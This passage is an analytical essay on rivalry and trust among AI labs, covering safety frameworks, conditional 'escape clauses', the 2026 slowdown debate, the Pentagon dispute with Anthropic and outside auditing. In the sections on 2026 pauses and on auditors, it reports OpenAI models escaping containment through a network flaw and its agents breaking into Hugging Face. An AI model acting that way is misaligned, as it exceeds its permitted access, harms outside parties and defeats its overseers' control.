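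Google's lead shaped OpenAI's early decisions. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He offered to cover any shortfall, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). The Verge Today (2024) reports that Altman proposed large pay rises because DeepMind seemed to be planning to "go to war over this". In February 2016, Musk wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

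In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. They accepted that he didn't intend to control AGI, but feared he would keep control once the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". Brockman and Sutskever were describing the commitment problem, even though they wanted to go on working with him. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He left in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

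OpenAI (2024) published these emails to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had a motive to choose the ones that made him look grasping. The trial didn't settle whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission, as Musk claimed, because the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). According to ABC News, each side accused the other of trying to control AGI.

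The founders were right about Google's resources. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of the company's AI groups, had about 100,000 of the chips used to train models, while OpenAI had 600. The following year Musk predicted that OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI then made such a change by creating a for-profit arm and raising billions, so its later success doesn't show he was wrong.

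There is much less evidence for the fear of Hassabis. The emails record what his rivals thought of him, and none of them had seen him with the power they feared. Nando de Freitas, who worked under Hassabis at DeepMind, calls most of what the rivals wrote "absolute rubbish" in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show*. He says DeepMind opened its labs to Musk and others, who abused its openness. His complaint is plausible, though he is defending his former colleagues. The leading lab's openness seems to have alarmed its visitors more than it reassured them.

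DeepMind's early response is known mainly from Altman's remark about pay. Google's clearest response was to merge DeepMind with Google Brain after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By then Google was reacting to a successful product, and would probably have reacted to any company that threatened its search business. Still, the founders' fear that one lab would dominate helped create a race among several. OpenAI came first, then Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, and then xAI. Brockman had also seen the danger of such a race, writing in January 2018 that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

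### What a safety framework tells a rival

A *safety framework* is a lab's published set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A typical rule requires certain safeguards once a model has a certain ability. For example, if a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the lab must block such requests and protect the model from theft.

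Publishing a framework constrains a lab because it would lose the trust of staff, customers and officials if it broke its own rules. But the lab can usually rewrite the rules, and it often loses little by doing so. A rival therefore learns more from a framework that has already made the lab give something up.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for signals of that kind in a study of how governments and companies can reveal their intentions in AI. One case was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had a version in 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT, saying that it hadn't wanted to speed up the AI race. CSET considered the delay a costly signal because Anthropic gave up revenue and let OpenAI define the market, whereas a lab that cared only about winning would have released Claude first.

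A sceptic could reply that nobody knew in 2022 how valuable being first would be, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up little by delaying its release. A small company also had ordinary reasons to wait, such as an unfinished product or a shortage of computing power. Few outsiders knew about the delay while it lasted, so it couldn't have persuaded a rival to slow down. The delay is decent evidence of what Anthropic's founders wanted in 2022, but weaker evidence about the company now that it has investors to satisfy and a lead to defend.

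### If a rival goes ahead without safeguards

All three labs have written an escape clause that applies if competitors are less careful. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do whatever happens from stricter standards it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

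| Lab and date of text | If rivals lack similar safeguards | If the lab can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | It keeps its own plans but isn't bound by the stricter industry standards | The stricter standards still don't bind it |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | It may relax its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk model, provided overall risk doesn't rise | The requirements stay in force |
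| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Unclear |

Such a clause can discourage cheating. Consider a rival with the payoffs of the aggressive state in the earlier example (5 for exploiting restraint, 4 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual racing). It would exploit an unconditional promise, since that gets it 5 rather than 4. But against a lab that matches what it sees the rival do, the rival does better to hold back, since racing would get it 2 and restraint gets it 4.

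This works only if the lab notices the cheating. If the rival has a probability *n* of hiding its weak safeguards, racing is worth 5*n* + 2(1 − *n*), or 2 + 3*n*, which is more than 4 once *n* is above two-thirds. Outsiders can't see much of a lab's safety work, so a rival might well expect to succeed that often. OpenAI's clause also depends on a rival releasing a model, so a lab could run a dangerous one internally for months without triggering the clause.

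The last column of the table matters most between labs that know little about each other. If both labs had OpenAI's clause, they would keep their safeguards, since neither could show that the other had dropped them. With Anthropic's clause, each could wait for proof that the other was following the stricter standards, even if both were willing to follow them. Anthropic's wording protects it better against an unscrupulous rival, while OpenAI's does more to stop careful labs from undercutting each other by mistake. But OpenAI's clause uses the word "may", so a rival still has to guess what OpenAI would do.

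### Promises weakened, strengthened and kept

Anthropic's original policy promised to halt work on a model that crossed certain risk thresholds without adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that promise in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company will no longer pause if it believes it has no lead over its competitors. A lab with a clear lead can pause without being overtaken, as the race models also suggest. But when several labs are close together, each can honestly believe that it isn't ahead, and then none of them pauses.

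Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up its promise to stop because it expected to face that choice later, when a rival would most have wanted to rely on the promise.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. It also raises the concern that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes it harder for labs and governments to trust each other in the future. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion,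 one participant points out that if the promise had always depended on what others did, Anthropic could have written that into the policy.

A practical argument also supports flexibility. In a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that with a rigid list, requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort, while the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. This is a good reason to replace bad tests with better ones, but it doesn't explain why a pause should depend on who is ahead.

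Other changes made the policy stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The company also sets itself goals with deadlines. One was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October. That is Anthropic's own assessment, but a specific goal with a deadline is easier to check than a promise to be careful.

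OpenAI's record is also mixed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that a model with "Critical" abilities would need safeguards during development as well as before release. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its coming model Astra might have reached that level in hacking, and it stopped some of the work until it could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI seems to have kept its promise even though this meant halting work. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. A rival would want to see whether the new rules were as strict as the old ones.

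*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) is the broadest scoring of companies' past promises. It covers the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. The study counted only what companies had disclosed. Some may have kept promises without saying so, particularly on security, but precautions that a rival doesn't know about can't reassure it.

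### Who slowed down in 2026?

Amodei's September essay gave his competitors a chance to show whether they wanted slower AI development. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected the replies, which were nearly all favourable.

| Lab head | Reply to the essay | Reported action by late November |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam Altman, OpenAI** | Agreed, and promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees | Paused training twice, once before the essay, and held back a model |
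| **Elon Musk, xAI** | "Dario is right" | Signed a voluntary accord at the White House |
| **Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind** | Called it the "right path forward", with details to work out | Google signed the accord |
| **Satya Nadella, Microsoft** | Backed independent auditors and wanted "more than just talk" | Announced a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models |

Musk had little to lose by agreeing to a general slowdown, which would bind everyone and help a lab that was behind, such as his, to catch up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. That would change what outsiders see more than what labs can do, and it would make the true gap harder to judge. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) describes a more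 useful idea of his, that competitors test each other's models before release. A lab that agreed to this would give its rivals an early look at its best work.

The companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September gave up little more. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the safeguards, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

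OpenAI has given up more by pausing its work. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that the company later presented this as a decision to focus on safety despite the competitive loss.

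The pause did set OpenAI back, since expensive computers stood idle while competitors kept working. But it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives than the company suggests. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits or new laws, so even a lab that cared only about profit might have stopped for 11 days. OpenAI paused because of the escape, not in reply to Amodei. Its first pause, which stopped one kind of training for two weeks, came in August, before he had written anything.

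Two other decisions are more informative to a rival, because delays without a fixed end are harder to explain as crisis management. In mid-September OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. On 30 November Altman went further and called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. OpenAI says it would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control, though it has not yet had to make that choice, and it asks other leading labs to adopt the same principle.

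Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised it would regardless of what other labs did. For as long as they stay, the evaluators take up staff time, are exposed to company secrets, and could write an unfavorable report. But the company also released Claude Fable 5.2 that autumn. This broke no promise, since Amodei had said that pacing didn't mean halting, but a competitor watching Anthropic's releases would have had little reason to slow down. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

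### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic loosen its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department said it had no interest in either, but wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Amodei replied that the company couldn't in good conscience agree. He said that today's AI was too unreliable to control weapons on its own, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democracy.

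Each side could be suspicious of the other's position. Anthropic could wonder why the department was fighting limits on uses it said it didn't want. The department could answer that laws and elected officials should decide how an army fights, and that a supplier that had refused once might refuse again in the middle of a war. Both readings are reasonable, even if neither side was lying.

City AM reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to cancel Anthropic's contracts or label the company a "supply chain risk". There was also talk of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The threats implied opposite judgements of Anthropic, since a government has no reason to compel a company to supply it if it considers that company a danger. By the autumn the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, while the agency that buys for civilian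 departments was expanding its own agreement with the company, according to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The refusal was a stronger signal than most. The contract, worth up to $200 million, was small for a company valued at about $380 billion, but the label could have driven away other customers who work for the Pentagon. Anthropic still held out against its own government. A sceptic could say that the refusal also pleased its staff and civilian customers. That same week, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of competition, so an outsider who judged the company's character from either decision alone would have misjudged it.

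The dispute made the limits seem broader than they were. In June Amodei wrote that democracies have a legitimate case for using fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, and he called for a ban on using them at home. He also wrote that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. An official could find that view alarming in a supplier, even if it was sincere.

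The dispute is useful evidence for Beijing too, where military researchers have treated American labs as an extension of the state. It showed that a leading lab could refuse the Pentagon, but also how much pressure Washington was prepared to use. A Chinese planner might therefore still assume that the military would get what it wanted in an emergency.

### Is safety talk a sales pitch?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the labs to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He said that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the request to relax competition law "a cartel by any other name". Jensen Huang of Nvidia suggested that labs talk up security problems because they plan to sell the solutions. These critics have interests too. Cohere competes with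 the large labs, and Nvidia sells more chips when those labs expand quickly.

Amodei says that people fear AI because its risks are real, not because it has a public relations problem. The best evidence on his side is that he has asked for rules that would burden Anthropic, including mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a model's release. The testing would apply only above a certain amount of computing power, so most small competitors would be exempt. Gomez's charge is stronger against an agreed limit on the speed of progress, which could keep today's leaders ahead.

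Sacks's challenge is weaker than it sounds, because a lab that stops alone doesn't stop the others, and an agreement among labs not to build something could break competition law. But The Indian Express reports that Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption from that law before starting work on common standards. If he is right, labs that blame the law for their lack of progress deserve some suspicion.

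Departing employees are more credible sources than chief executives. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to say this isn't promoting the company's products. The resignation is good evidence that some insiders believe the danger is real, though they could be mistaken about its size. It also counts against the labs' claims to be handling that danger well.

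### What outside auditors can settle

An auditor can't see a lab's motives but doesn't need to, because a lab that tests its models thoroughly to impress investors has still tested them. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring in place and says the system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. An evaluator with the same records could repeat that test to check the claim.

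The lab still controls much of what the public learns. When the evaluator METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a rival has to take the conclusion on trust. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the White House accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two labs could therefore both pass an audit and have very different safeguards.

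A shared auditor would help most with the escape clauses. Anthropic says it will follow the stricter standards when it can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same, but it currently has few ways to find out. Evaluators working inside every leading American lab could tell each lab whether the others were complying, without revealing secrets. They couldn't vouch for Chinese labs such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, so if Anthropic counts those labs as relevant competitors, its condition still wouldn't be met.
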